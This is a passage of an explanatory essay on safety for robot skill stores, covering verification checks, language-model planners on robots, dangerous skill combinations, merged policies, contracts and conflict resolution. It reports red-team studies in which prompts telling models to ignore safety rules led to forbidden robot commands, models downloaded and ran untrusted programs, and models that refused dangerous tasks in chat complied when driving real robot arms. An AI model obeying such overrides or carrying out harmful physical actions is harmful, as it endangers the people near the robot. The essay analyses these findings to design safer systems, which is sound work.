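Metere ran 27,000 simulations of this check. The check raised no false alarms in 5,400 clean runs and caught all 21,600 planted faults. The planted faults were of the four kinds that make D and S differ by definition, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. In a separate experiment, language models produced 4,816 hostile requests, and Metere's open-source software stopped 76.3% of them without blocking any legitimate requests. A fuller version stopped 80.2% but blocked 0.6% of legitimate requests. Metere attributes the misses to requests that contained no real attack, such as refusals and garbled text.

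Neither experiment tested the main argument, because neither measured whether people read requests more carefully when they get fewer of them, or whether skills at the tested level cause less harm in use. The declared level is the weakest part of the scheme, since one person's reading of a file is enough to stop requests about the actions the file lists, and that person could easily miss how a planner will interpret an instruction.

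Metere acknowledges that the check also can't detect the wrong content in the right place, such as false figures in a file that the agent had permission to edit. For a robot, the check would miss much more, because nobody can compare a whole corridor before and after a run as exactly as a program can compare files. A log could show that the robot put a cup on the right table, but not that it put the cup down gently or kept clear of the resident's hand.

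Almost every physical movement is irreversible in Metere's sense, so an unverified robot skill would need approval for nearly every step. A care home could instead ask for approval once per task. For example, a care worker could confirm each hot drink delivery until the tray skill has made enough trips in that building without a problem.

### Language models connected to robots

Researchers have connected robots to this kind of agent software. *Robot Context Protocol (RCP)* (2025) describes an adapter that lets language models read a robot's state and send it commands. *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (2026) uses the Model Context Protocol to give a language model a robot's map, position and camera images, and lets the model direct the robot's existing navigation software without changing it.

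In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw itself to a wheeled robot, a four-legged robot and Unitree's G1 humanoid. On the wheeled robot, they gave four language models the same ten hostile requests, such as telling the model to ignore the safety rules, ten times each. Depending on the model, 9% to 43% of the requests led to at least one forbidden command. On the G1, the range was 14% to 54%. The ROSClaw software blocked every forbidden command on both robots. But it mainly checked speed and which of the robot's functions the model could use. It didn't prevent collisions in general, and a robot can hurt someone while staying under its speed limit.

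The hostile requests came from users, not skill files, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about skills. Another part of it is more relevant to written instructions. Cardenas and colleagues told the wheeled robot to "shake and bake", an American phrase for hurrying up, and kept the robot, tools and limits the same across models. One model turned the robot from side to side and then drove it forward, while another only drove it forward for a second. A skill made of written instructions can therefore produce different movements after the platform maker changes the planner's model, even if the skill's developer changes nothing. Approval of such a skill should specify the model as well as the robot.

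Experience with agent skills also suggests that a robot store should review a skill's text as seriously as its code and expect attackers, or at least careless copies, soon after opening. Robot makers have one advantage over makers of software agents because they can limit a robot's speed and force regardless of what text the planner receives.

The largest difference is that an attack on a robot aims at a physical result, as *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) notes. A broken hip can't be reversed the way a stolen password can be changed within minutes. ClawHub could reasonably leave suspicious skills on sale with a warning, which 38% of its skills carried at the end of May. A robot store should prevent such a skill from controlling the motors until somebody has tested it on a robot with no residents nearby.

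## When skills that are safe alone become unsafe together

A store could test every skill on a real robot and still sell a care home a dangerous combination, because each test covers only one skill. Even if every skill in a set passes a safety test alone, the whole set may not pass. Many sets do, and engineers can sometimes prove this in advance, but they need more information than the separate test results provide.

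### Two safe skills and a locked drawer

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves the claim with three capabilities and one rule. A capability is something a system can do, and a rule states which capabilities together make another one possible. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything a system that starts with A can do. To find it, one applies each rule whose inputs are all present, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden.

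Let the capabilities be u₁, u₂ and f, with f forbidden, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

In the care home, the kitchen knives might be in a locked drawer. One skill opens locked drawers (u₁) but never picks anything up. The object-fetching skill (u₂) hands a named object to whoever asked for it but can't open the drawer. With both skills, the robot can hand a knife to a resident's visiting grandchild (f), even though each skill works as its developer promised.

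The rule must require both capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, any chain of rules leading to the knife would start from a single capability, and the skill with that capability would have failed when tested alone.

Spera concedes that this is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians knew equivalent results decades ago, and security researchers have long studied attackers who combine privileges that look harmless separately. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to AI systems assembled from parts.

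Better component design can sometimes fix the problem, although the paper argues that it can't. If a store banned every skill that opens locked drawers, the remaining skills couldn't combine to break this rule. But the staff would lose a useful skill, and the store would have to know about the rule beforehand.

In the paper's model, every subset of a safe set is also safe, because adding a capability can create a danger but never remove one. This result doesn't carry over to robots. Uninstalling the care home robot's skill for giving way to people would leave a much more dangerous set of skills.

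If somebody has written down the rules, a program can check a given set of skills very quickly, so a robot could repeat the check at every installation. A program can also confirm that an unsafe combination is minimal by repeating the check with each capability removed in turn, so Spera's claim that this is computationally hard looks like a mistake. Testing pairs of skills on a robot is no substitute for knowing the rules, because a rule can involve three skills, and fifty skills form 19,600 groups of three.

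The theorem does not establish how often bad combinations occur. In 900 recorded sequences of tool use by software agents, Spera found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Most such steps have harmless results, though, such as a travel itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel.

### How often software skills combine badly

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill store. They downloaded 1,520 skills and had a program label each one with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the internet. They defined ten forbidden combinations. For example, a skill set that can read files and send data could leak private documents.

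The program found that each of 869 skills contained a forbidden combination on its own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 possible pairs. In 47,075 of those pairs (22.25%), the two skills together contained a forbidden combination.

Most of these were false alarms. The program searched for certain words as well as code, so a description containing "no API keys needed" could count as access to passwords and keys. The team sampled 20 matches for each of the ten combinations. Two language models assessed each sampled match, and a human auditor made the final decision, upholding 39 of the 200. After weighting by how common each combination is, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of matches are real risks, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

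That percentage applies to matches rather than pairs, and one pair can match several combinations. The flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches, of which about 14,400 would be real. Each risky pair has at least one real match, so by this estimate at most 6.8% of all pairs are risky. The team's rougher estimate is 4%. Even at that rate, someone who installed 20 of these skills at random would have 190 pairs, about eight of them risky.

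The study is limited because it used only one auditor, who saw the language models' answers before deciding, and because it examined only pairs of skills. A "risky" pair is one where the conditions for harm are present, which doesn't mean that anyone was harmed.

### The planner's share of the risk

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a risky pair makes an agent more likely to do harm. They asked six language models to download a program from the internet and run it, a common way to infect a computer. They ran each model three times per condition and changed only the skills described to it between conditions.

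| Skills installed | Runs in which the model complied |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill of the pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed, and the risky pair did no worse than an unrelated one. Skills determine what an agent can do, but whether it does it depended far more on the model that plans its actions. In a related test with three Claude models that could issue real commands, Haiku 4.5 issued commands to download and run the program in all nine trials, Opus 4.7 downloaded it without running it in eight and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

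This should give a robot store little reassurance. The six models in the control only had to reply in text, which requires no skill modules. A robot without the drawer skill can't reach the knives whatever its planner decides, so installing that skill changes what the robot can do.

The control also used an openly risky request, but combinations can cause harm during ordinary work too. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks in which an agent passes one skill's output to the next. In one set, one skill found a target and another acted on it. This led to harm in 33.6% of trials, but almost never when the agent used either skill alone. In another set, a security-checking skill approved something harmful, and most of the models then installed it in more than 80% of trials. Audit notes from an earlier skill also raised the rate of risky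 approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%, because the models treated advice as permission.

Xie and colleagues designed the tasks to contain a harmful path, so these rates don't show how common such paths are. But the same kind of failure could easily happen on a robot. For example, a room-scanning skill might scan only half the room and report "no people detected", and the planner might then let the robot carry hot soup quickly.

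A care home's planner might not refuse even a request to give a child a knife. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading language models five dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 25% when they wrote programs that called pick-and-place functions, which is close to how a planner calls skills. When they directed the grippers of a real two-armed robot, they refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all the requests in text but never refused when it controlled the real robot.

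Missing information doesn't explain the whole drop. When given a list that identified the can's contents, the models refused to plan the burner task in 51 of 70 text samples, but they never refused it when they controlled the simulated robot with the same list. Sun and colleagues used only one wording per task, so the exact rates could change with other wordings, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

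The learned policy under the planner may not stop the action either. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained policies only on safe tasks and tested them on matched dangerous ones that needed the same movement, such as handing a baby a knife instead of a toy. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones, in simulation and on a real arm.

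### A pan still in the gripper

Robot skills can also be unsafe in combination when every request is innocent and the planner makes sensible choices. These cases arise from the robot's body and the room it is in, so software studies mostly miss them.

Suppose the care home adds a greeting skill, which waves the robot's right hand when a visitor arrives. Its developer tested the wave and found that it needs one metre of clear space. A cook asks for a heavy pan, and the fetching skill carries it to the counter and reports success with the pan still in the gripper. A visitor then walks in and the robot waves. The pan adds 40 cm to the robot's reach, so it can hit somebody standing 1.2 metres away, even though both skills did what their developers had tested.

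*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo et al., 2026) measured how much such leftovers matter in simulated household tasks. When each skill started from a clean state taken from a human demonstration, picking up worked in 28 of 29 trials, placing an object inside something in 11 of 13, and moving to a target in 27 of 35. An agent then chained the same skills into ten tasks, such as making popcorn, with three attempts at each. On average, the robot completed only 19.5% of the steps.

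Accumulated errors explain only part of this. In tests of single skills, 90 of 104 trials succeeded, or about 87%. If every step in the ten tasks had succeeded at that rate, and any failure had ended the task, the robot would have completed about 45% of the steps on average. The real agent could retry after a failure, which should have raised the figure. The comparison is rough because the team scored single skills and whole tasks differently, but much of the remaining gap probably comes from the state in which each skill left the robot and the room.

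A skill can succeed and still leave the robot in a position where the next skill can't work. A robot that has moved "to the can" may see the can but be too far away to grasp it, and an open door may hide the next object from the camera. Rui and colleagues tightened the check after each movement to require that the target be within arm's reach. This exposed 12 more cases in which the robot was not ready, and the robot then completed the radio task. But a better check can't help when the policy never reaches a ready state, which is what happened at most handovers.

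Researchers have several ways to make skills fit together. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) trains each skill from the states in which the previous one actually ends. *SkillWeave* (2026) steers the end of one skill towards states from which the next can start. Many of these methods suit a single company better than a store because they require knowing which skill comes next. *BOSS* (2025) points out that earlier methods for chaining skills also assume someone can keep training the skills. The buyer of a sealed skill usually can't. *AtomBridge* (2026) is more practical for a store because it leaves the policies unchanged and adds a movement between them that brings the robot to a suitable starting position.

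Switching between skills can also be dangerous. A walking robot that switches with one foot in the air may fall, even if both skills are stable once running. *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier methods choose when to switch, but not which of the next skill's possible starting states is best to aim for.

Skills that run at the same time can interfere with each other because they share one body. The fetching skill may turn the head to search a shelf while the skill for giving way needs the camera to face the corridor. Skills that control different limbs can also interfere, since reaching forward shifts the robot's weight and changes how it has to walk. The skills also share a processor, so a compute-heavy vision model could delay a stop command.

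Heat and wear add up over a longer time. Suppose a shoulder motor starts at 30°C and must stay below 70°C, and each of two skills heats it by 25°C. Either skill alone brings it to 55°C. If the skills run back to back and the motor has no time to cool, it reaches 80°C and may shut down while the robot is holding a tray. A developer who tests each skill separately, always starting with a cool robot, won't see this failure.

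### Merging separately trained policies

Developers can also combine learned skills inside one neural network. They start from a shared base model, train a copy for each task, and merge the changes to the network's weights. Often each set of changes is an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the base model's weights unchanged. Merging avoids training on all the tasks together, but it produces a new policy that nobody has tested.

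Averaging the weights of two networks that each work correctly can produce one that doesn't. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 0.5, and another multiplies by 0.5 and then by 2. Both return the input unchanged. A network with the average weights multiplies by 1.25 twice, so its output is 56% too large.

*MergeVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied standard merging methods to robot policies trained for different tasks, and every merged policy had a success rate of zero. With four tasks, about 75% of the adapter weights mattered to only one task, so merging mostly mixed in changes that were irrelevant or harmful to the others. The researchers then redesigned the network, switched on only the weights relevant to the current task, and kept the final layers separate for each task. This version succeeded in 90% of trials on a real robot arm.

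Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Together or Merge Later?*, traced part of the problem to the layers that translate between the network's internal numbers and physical movements. When every policy used the same translation layers, average success after merging rose from 17.0% to 52.8% on 18 simulated kitchen tasks. Merging only the adapters relevant to the task raised it to 64.7%, close to the separate policies' 65.6%.

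An average success rate across tasks can hide a change that matters for safety. When Zhang and colleagues simply averaged the adapters, success at turning on a kettle rose from 74% to 96%, while success at turning off a stove fell from 50% to 14%, with 50 trials behind each figure. Their better method turned off the stove in 42% of trials, still below the separate policy's 50%, though a difference that small could be chance.

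Skills can interfere with each other even when each has been carefully vetted. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes merging four language-model adapters after an audit had found no defects in them. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 70.7% to 60.3%. Merging the adapters at half strength brought it back to 70.5%, so the loss depended heavily on how they were merged.

Additional training can also weaken the refusals a language model learned in safety training, even if the new data is harmless, as *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) and *SafeMERGE* (2025) both report. Merging models can make this problem worse or better, depending on what is merged. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging a model with the version from before its instruction training lowered its score on a test of toxic language. *SafeMERGE* repairs the damage from additional training by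 merging only the affected layers with those of a model trained for safety.

This evidence comes from text, and the robot-merging teams mainly measured task success, which doesn't show whether a merged policy still avoids dangerous tasks. Robot training can also erase some of the base model's understanding of images and language, which *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) tries to recover by merging. A policy that has lost some of this understanding may be less able to tell a knife from a spoon. A store should therefore treat a merged policy as a new skill and test it from the beginning.

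### Joining contracts end to end

Engineers can use contracts, which specify each skill's assumptions (A) and guarantees (G), to combine skills without testing every set from scratch. If one skill runs after another, the engineer has to show that G₁ ⇒ A₂, meaning that the first skill's guarantees satisfy the second skill's assumptions. The two skills then have a joint contract, (A₁, G₂), under which the second skill's guarantees hold at the end if the first skill's assumptions hold at the start.

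The contracts for the pan could look like this:

| Skill | Assumes | Guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetching | The object is within reach and weighs under 5 kg | The object is at the destination |
| Greeting | The right hand is empty and nobody is within 1 metre | The robot touches nobody |

"The object is at the destination" is true while the robot holds the pan over the counter. That condition doesn't imply that the hand is empty, so G₁ ⇒ A₂ fails. An engineer, or a program if the contracts are in formal logic, can find this gap without switching on a robot.

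There are several ways to close this gap. The fetching developer could add "and the hand is empty" to the guarantee, and change the skill to make that true. The greeting developer could test the wave while the robot is holding pans, and require more clear space. Or the planner could insert a skill for putting things down, which guarantees an empty hand but assumes a clear surface. That last choice makes the kitchen staff responsible for keeping the counter clear.

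No skill can guarantee where visitors stand, so the robot has to check that nobody is within 1 metre just before waving and keep checking during the wave. The fetching skill must also leave the other skills' assumptions intact. If it drips water on the floor, it may break the tray skill's assumptions about the floor without violating its own contract.

Failure rates also add up. If each of two skills breaks its guarantee at most once in 1,000 attempts, the sequence fails at most about twice in 1,000, even if the failures are related. This limit holds only if the second skill's rate applies to the states the first skill produces. Suppose the tray skill spills one time in ten when the cup starts near the tray's edge, and never otherwise. If 1% of its test trips started that way, its measured rate is 1 in 1,000. A fetching skill that always puts the cup near the edge raises the rate to 1 in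 10 without breaking any written assumption. The tray developer needs to state the rate for the worst permitted starting position or exclude cups near the edge from the guarantee.

Skills that run at the same time are harder to guarantee because each may rely on the other. The tray skill keeps the cup level if the walking is smooth, and the walking is smooth if the tray skill doesn't shift its load suddenly. This reasoning is circular, but an engineer can often make it valid by showing that both conditions hold at the start, and that each skill will keep its guarantee at the next moment if the other has kept its own so far. If the two skills have incompatible requirements, no such argument will work, and somebody has to decide which requirement takes priority.

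### When safety does carry over

The simplest case is a shared invariant, a condition that every skill preserves. Suppose that whenever a skill starts with the robot holding nothing sharp, the robot holds nothing sharp throughout. Then the same is true of any sequence of those skills, so nobody has to test them in pairs for that property. Unless the fetching skill was designed not to pick up knives, it would fail to preserve this condition when tested alone, and the danger would show up before anyone installed the drawer skill.

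An invariant is harder to preserve when skills act together. Two skills could each add 0.3 metres per second to the speed of the same hand and together exceed a limit of 0.5 metres per second, so the invariant has to cover their combined command.

Skills that are safe alone also stay safe together when they don't share motors, sensors, processor time, objects, floor space or anything else that matters. Few skills on a humanoid are completely separate in this way, but partial separation still reduces testing. If 50 skills fall into five groups of ten, and skills in different groups can't affect each other, only 225 pairs need testing instead of 1,225.

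Where skills share a body, engineers can verify the handovers. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) describes an older idea from robot control, in which one controller "prepares" another if the first one's goal lies inside the region where the second works. Behavior trees apply this idea. A behavior tree is a diagram of actions and conditions that the robot checks many times a second, and each part returns "success", "failure" or "running". In a sequence, the second action runs only while the first returns "success". If somebody puts a pan back into the robot's hand, the condition "hand empty" fails and the tree goes back to the action that puts things down.

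*Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (Sprague and Ögren, 2018) uses two results about such sequences. One is that the whole sequence finishes if both parts finish within a time limit and the first part's success states are exactly those where the second can finish or already has. The time limits add up, so parts that take at most 60 and 30 seconds take at most 90 seconds together.

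The other result is more useful for a skill store because the second part can be anything, including a learned policy from an unknown developer. The first part has to be "safeguarding", meaning that it takes control in a buffer zone around the danger and always gets the robot out safely. The buffer must be wide enough that the second part cannot cross it between two checks. If the robot moves at no more than 1 metre per second and checks 20 times a second, it covers at most 5 cm between checks, so the buffer must be wider than 5 cm, with extra room for braking. The proof also has to cover changes in speed as well as position.

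Under these conditions, the skill for giving way could keep the robot away from people whatever the fetching policy does. Sprague and Ögren also add a time limit, so that if the learned controller takes too long, a conventional controller that provably reaches the goal takes over. The combination is then safe and certain to finish, provided the safety part doesn't keep interrupting the conventional controller. They illustrate the method by balancing a pole on a cart, a much simpler task than working in a care home.

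The proof covers only the dangers that engineers designed the safeguard to prevent. A skill that keeps the robot away from people doesn't stop it from handing someone a knife. The proof also depends on the robot's physical limits. If carrying a heavy pan doubles the braking distance, a buffer calculated for empty hands is too small. Running several parts at once needs further analysis. For example, *Handling Concurrency in Behavior Trees* (2021) coordinates parallel actions by sometimes disabling parts of the tree, and works out when the tree as a whole keeps its properties.

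### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A serious objection to contracts is that they cover only what somebody thought to write. The developer of the greeting skill might never have imagined the robot holding a pan. If the contract didn't require the right hand to be empty, every formal check would pass and the robot would still hit the visitor.

The objection is correct, but a platform maker can reduce the damage from omissions. It can give every developer the same list of things to report at the end of a skill, such as what each hand holds, the robot's posture, motor temperatures, and any doors or appliances the skill has changed. If a developer leaves an item blank, the planner treats it as unknown and checks it before starting another skill. An omission then usually delays the robot by a few seconds. The platform maker can also require an empty hand by default, so a developer who wants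 the robot to wave while holding something must request an exception and show test results.

Resetting the robot between skills covers some of what the list omits. Reachy Mini already returns to its default position when an app ends. But a humanoid holding a hot pan can't safely do the same, and a reset doesn't close a drawer that an earlier skill left open.

Trials of whole tasks, like those of Rui and colleagues, can show which items are missing from the list. After one robot waves a pan, the platform maker can add "hand empty" to the list for every robot. But somebody may get hurt before the list is long enough, and no check will find a condition missing from both the list and the trials. A guarantee for a set of skills should therefore state which dangers its contracts cover, so that the care home knows for which other dangers it still relies on testing and on staff who watch the robot.

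## Conflicts between the requirements of different skills

Contracts can also show that two skills have requirements no robot could meet together. Suppose the tray skill's contract limits braking to 1 m/s², because harder braking spills a full cup, and the give-way skill's contract requires the robot to stop within 0.2 m when somebody steps in front of it. A robot that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 1 m/s, braking at the tray skill's limit, the robot needs 1²/(2 × 1) = 0.5 m to stop. Stopping within 0.2 m would require braking at 1²/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5 m/s².

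At a lower speed, the robot can satisfy both requirements. The highest speed from which it can stop in 0.2 m, braking at 1 m/s², is √(2 × 1 × 0.2), or about 0.63 m/s. At that speed, a 30 m corridor takes 48 seconds instead of 30. A real robot also takes time to react, so it would need a slightly lower cap, about 0.54 m/s for a delay of 0.1 seconds.

The speed cap only works if someone notices the conflict before the robot moves. If a resident steps out while the robot is travelling at 1 m/s, the robot will either spill the tea or stop too late.

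### A conflict is not a fault

Two requirements conflict in a situation if both are legitimate and the robot cannot satisfy both from there. For example, the tray and give-way requirements conflict at 1 m/s but not at 0.5 m/s. Conflict is one kind of feature interaction, the wider term for unwanted behavior that occurs when independently developed functions affect each other. Skills can also cause harm together without conflicting requirements, as when one opens the knife drawer and another hands over the knife.

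When a skill breaks its own contract, its developer can repair it. Repair doesn't settle a conflict between two skills, because both already work as their developers intended. *IotSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar distinction for smart homes, listing buggy apps, device failures and bad interactions between apps as separate causes of danger.

The store should remove a malicious skill instead of looking for a compromise, because nobody needs to respect its purpose. Such a skill can be hard to recognize, though, because an attacker can make it look useful and still design it to conflict with another skill. In *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018) wrote five apps for Samsung's SmartThings system that each looked useful. When they installed all five together, NightCare could disable BurglarFinder, and a burglar could then break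 in without setting off an alert.

### Apps that share a house

Robot skill stores seem too new to have a record of such conflicts. The closest large-scale evidence is from smart homes, where apps from independent developers also control physical devices in a shared space.

Trimananda, Aqajari and colleagues (2020) collected 267 SmartThings apps for *Understanding and Automatically Detecting Conflicting Interactions between Smart Home IoT Applications*. Of the 35,511 possible pairs, they read the code of the 2,844 that seemed able to affect each other.

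| How the two apps could affect each other | Pairs examined | Pairs in conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They use the same device | 1,438 | 829 (58%) |
| One changes something in the room that the other senses | 325 | 294 (90%) |
| They use the same setting, such as "Home" or "Away" | 1,081 | 124 (11%) |

Roughly 3.5% of all possible pairs of these apps conflict. Someone who installed ten of them at random would have 45 pairs and, at that rate, one or two conflicts.

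In one pair, a fire-alarm app unlocks the door when it detects smoke, and another app locks the door when somebody leaves home. If one person escapes from a fire carrying the tag that tells the system who is home, the door locks behind them. Giving one app exclusive control for a while, the usual way to keep two programs from interfering, would not help here. If the locking app kept control until the resident returned, the fire-alarm app couldn't unlock the door at all. A robot would have the same problem if the tray skill had exclusive control of the legs.

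When no rule settles a conflict, the outcome can depend on chance. Chi and colleagues had two apps send opposite commands to the same window opener. In some runs the opener's switch only turned on, in others it only turned off, and in others it did both, in either order.

The 90% in the table is probably much too high for real homes, because Trimananda and colleagues assumed that every device was close enough to affect the relevant sensor and counted almost any such effect as a conflict. *IoTSafe Enforcing Safety and Security Policy with Real IoT Physical Interaction Discovery* tested devices as well as code, and confirmed 39 of 130 potential physical interactions. The same caution applies to the 162 possible chains through the physical surroundings that *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* counts among 185 SmartThings apps, and to the estimate by Wang, Datta and colleagues,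 in *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, that 66% of households could have a dangerous interaction between rules. Wang, Datta and colleagues constructed those households from the installation counts of 315,393 published automations rather than observing real ones.

A smaller study in a real house is more convincing. For *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2021) set up 39 apps there with 14 devices and six sensors. Their software predicted 16 harmful or unwanted interactions, and they reproduced all 16 in the house. Earlier tools would have found at most two. In one case, a robot vacuum started cleaning after the residents left, a motion sensor detected it, and another app unlocked the patio door. A care home's delivery robot could similarly set off a sensor meant to detect residents who get up at night.

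The layout of the room also affects which problems occur. When the team moved the television and two sensors, three of the physical effects behind the problems disappeared and two new ones appeared. A check made when the robot arrives could therefore be out of date once somebody rearranges the lounge.

Software can find many conflicts before they happen. Trimananda and colleagues built a tool that detected about 96% of the conflicts they could test, including 38 between apps sharing a device that the team had missed when reading the code. But the tool explores the apps' possible states by running their code, which isn't practical for a learned policy.

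Language models can help find conflicts if they are given information about how the devices affect each other. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, tested a model on 203 automation rules for 70 apartments. Given only the text of the rules, the model had an F1 score of 0.59. This score has a maximum of 1 and is lowered by missed conflicts and false alarms. It rose to 0.79 when the model was also given a map of the devices and their physical effects, and to 0.95 when worked examples were added to the map. A robot's planner would probably need a similar map, because the text of a cleaning rule doesn't mention the patio door.

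### Letting one skill win

The simplest way to settle a conflict is a fixed priority. If the give-way skill ranks above the tray skill, the robot brakes at 2.5 m/s² whenever the two conflict. This is fast and easy to predict, but it ignores the lower-ranked requirement even when relaxing the higher-ranked one slightly would be enough to meet it. If the tea is hot and the resident is close, hard braking could spill it and scald the resident, whom the give-way rule is meant to protect.

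A second method chooses the safest value for each variable. This often works well for speed, because the robot can use the lowest speed any skill requests. Braking has no safest value, because gentle braking protects the tea but hard braking protects the resident. Choosing each variable separately can also produce a movement that neither developer tested. Suppose the give-way skill commands a quick step to the side and the tray skill commands slow movement straight ahead. Combining the lower speed with the sharper turn produces a slow sidestep, which may leave the robot in the resident's way.

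The platform maker could instead state a property for the whole robot, such as "nobody gets hurt". The robot then predicts the result of each skill's command and picks the command more likely to preserve that property. This handles the hot tea better, provided the robot's model covers liquids. If it covers only collisions, the robot will choose hard braking every time.

### A drone with an organ and a low battery

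In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) object that all three methods pick a winner and discard the rest. They propose relaxing one or both requirements by the least amount that makes them compatible.

The paper's example is a drone carrying an organ to a hospital. Turbulence drains the battery, so the safe-landing feature directs the drone to the nearest land, but the delivery planner directs it to keep flying to the hospital. Landing early could prevent the patient from getting the organ, and flying on could crash the drone. If the landing feature acts only at a lower battery level, the drone may be able to deliver the organ and still land safely.

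To measure "the least amount", the researchers write requirements in a formal language called signal temporal logic. Each requirement gets a score, called robustness, for how far the drone is from breaking it. For a drone that must stay above 5 m, the score at 10 m is +5. If the drone must stay above 5 m for two seconds and passes through heights of 6, 3 and 5.5 m in that time, the score is −2, because the score is taken at the worst moment. Lowering the required height or shortening the period weakens the requirement.

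Formally, two requirements φ and ψ conflict if, given what has happened so far, no predicted future satisfies both (φ ∧ ψ). When they conflict, the software looks for weaker versions φ′ and ψ′, within bounds set by the user, and for a series of commands that satisfies φ′ ∧ ψ′. It picks the solution with the smallest total weakening.

The team tested four features in simulation, two on each of two drones.

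| Drone | Feature | Original requirement | Weakest version allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organ delivery | Delivery planner | Fly fast enough to arrive on time | The same |
| Organ delivery | Safe landing | Begin landing when the battery falls below 40% | Below 20% |
| Surveillance | Runaway enforcer | Stay more than 10 m from a pursuing drone | More than 2 m |
| Surveillance | Boundary enforcer | When within 20 m of the boundary, get more than 20 m away | More than 2 m away |

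Each drone flew 25 random scenarios four times, twice with weakening and twice with a fixed priority. On both drones, weakening gave a better average score across the two requirements. A fixed priority gave the best score for whichever requirement it put first and a large violation of the other.

The worst-case results were less encouraging. Weakening always kept the safe-landing feature within its 20% bound, but no method guaranteed delivery on time. Near the boundary, the lowest score was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 with a fixed priority, so both broke even the weakest version of the requirement. Sometimes the drone could no longer avoid the boundary. The software then found no solution and fell back on one feature's command, as it would under a fixed priority. The researchers had expected weakening to protect the minimum requirements better, but concluded that the results didn't support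 this. They advise against using weakening for functions such as emergency braking.

It is also too slow for the tray. The calculation took 0.28 seconds on average, which was fast enough for a drone that updated its commands every half second. But a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 28 cm in that time, and it has to stop within 20 cm.

The method also implicitly ranks the requirements. Suppose the tray skill's developer accepts braking of up to 2 m/s² in an emergency, and the give-way skill's developer accepts a stop within 0.3 m. From 1 m/s, any braking rate between about 1.67 and 2 m/s² satisfies both. If the total weakening is the extra braking plus the extra distance in metres, it is smallest at 1.67 m/s², which reduces the risk of spilling the tea. With distance in centimetres, it is smallest at 2 m/s², which leaves the resident more room. An engineer can rescale the two scores so that the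 result doesn't depend on the choice of units, but the scale still determines how much extra braking is acceptable to shorten the stop by a centimetre.

### Rules in ranked order

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) presents a way to make such rankings explicit for self-driving cars. It assumes that a car may have to break a rule for a greater cause, so each rule measures how badly a planned movement breaks it, not just whether it does.

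A rulebook is a pair ⟨R, ≤⟩, where R is a finite set of rules and ≤ ranks some or all of them. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), one of two rules can rank higher, the two can be equivalent, or they can be incomparable. When all the rules are in a single order, a car can compare two movements on the most important rule and use the next one only to break a tie. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a structure in which all rules are comparable and violation scores range from 0 (satisfied) to 1.

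A rulebook for the care-home robot could split the give-way requirement into two rules: touch nobody, and stop within 0.2 m. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s and a resident steps out 0.3 m ahead.

| Braking | Stopping distance | Touches the resident | Above the tray limit by | Beyond 0.2 m by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m/s² | 0.5 m | Yes | 0 | 0.3 m |
| 2 m/s² | 0.25 m | No | 1 m/s² | 0.05 m |
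| 2.5 m/s² | 0.2 m | No | 1.5 m/s² | 0 |

"Touch nobody" ranks first and rules out the gentlest braking. If the tray limit ranks second, the robot brakes at 2 m/s². If the 0.2 m rule ranks second, it brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the rulebook doesn't rank those two, either choice is acceptable and the robot needs another way to choose. Ranking whole skills would not allow the first ordering, which puts the tray limit between the two parts of the give-way requirement.

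A weakness of strict ranking is that the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If the top rule rewarded every extra millimetre of clearance, the robot would throw the tray to gain one more. A threshold prevents this by treating any clearance above, say, 3 cm as good enough.

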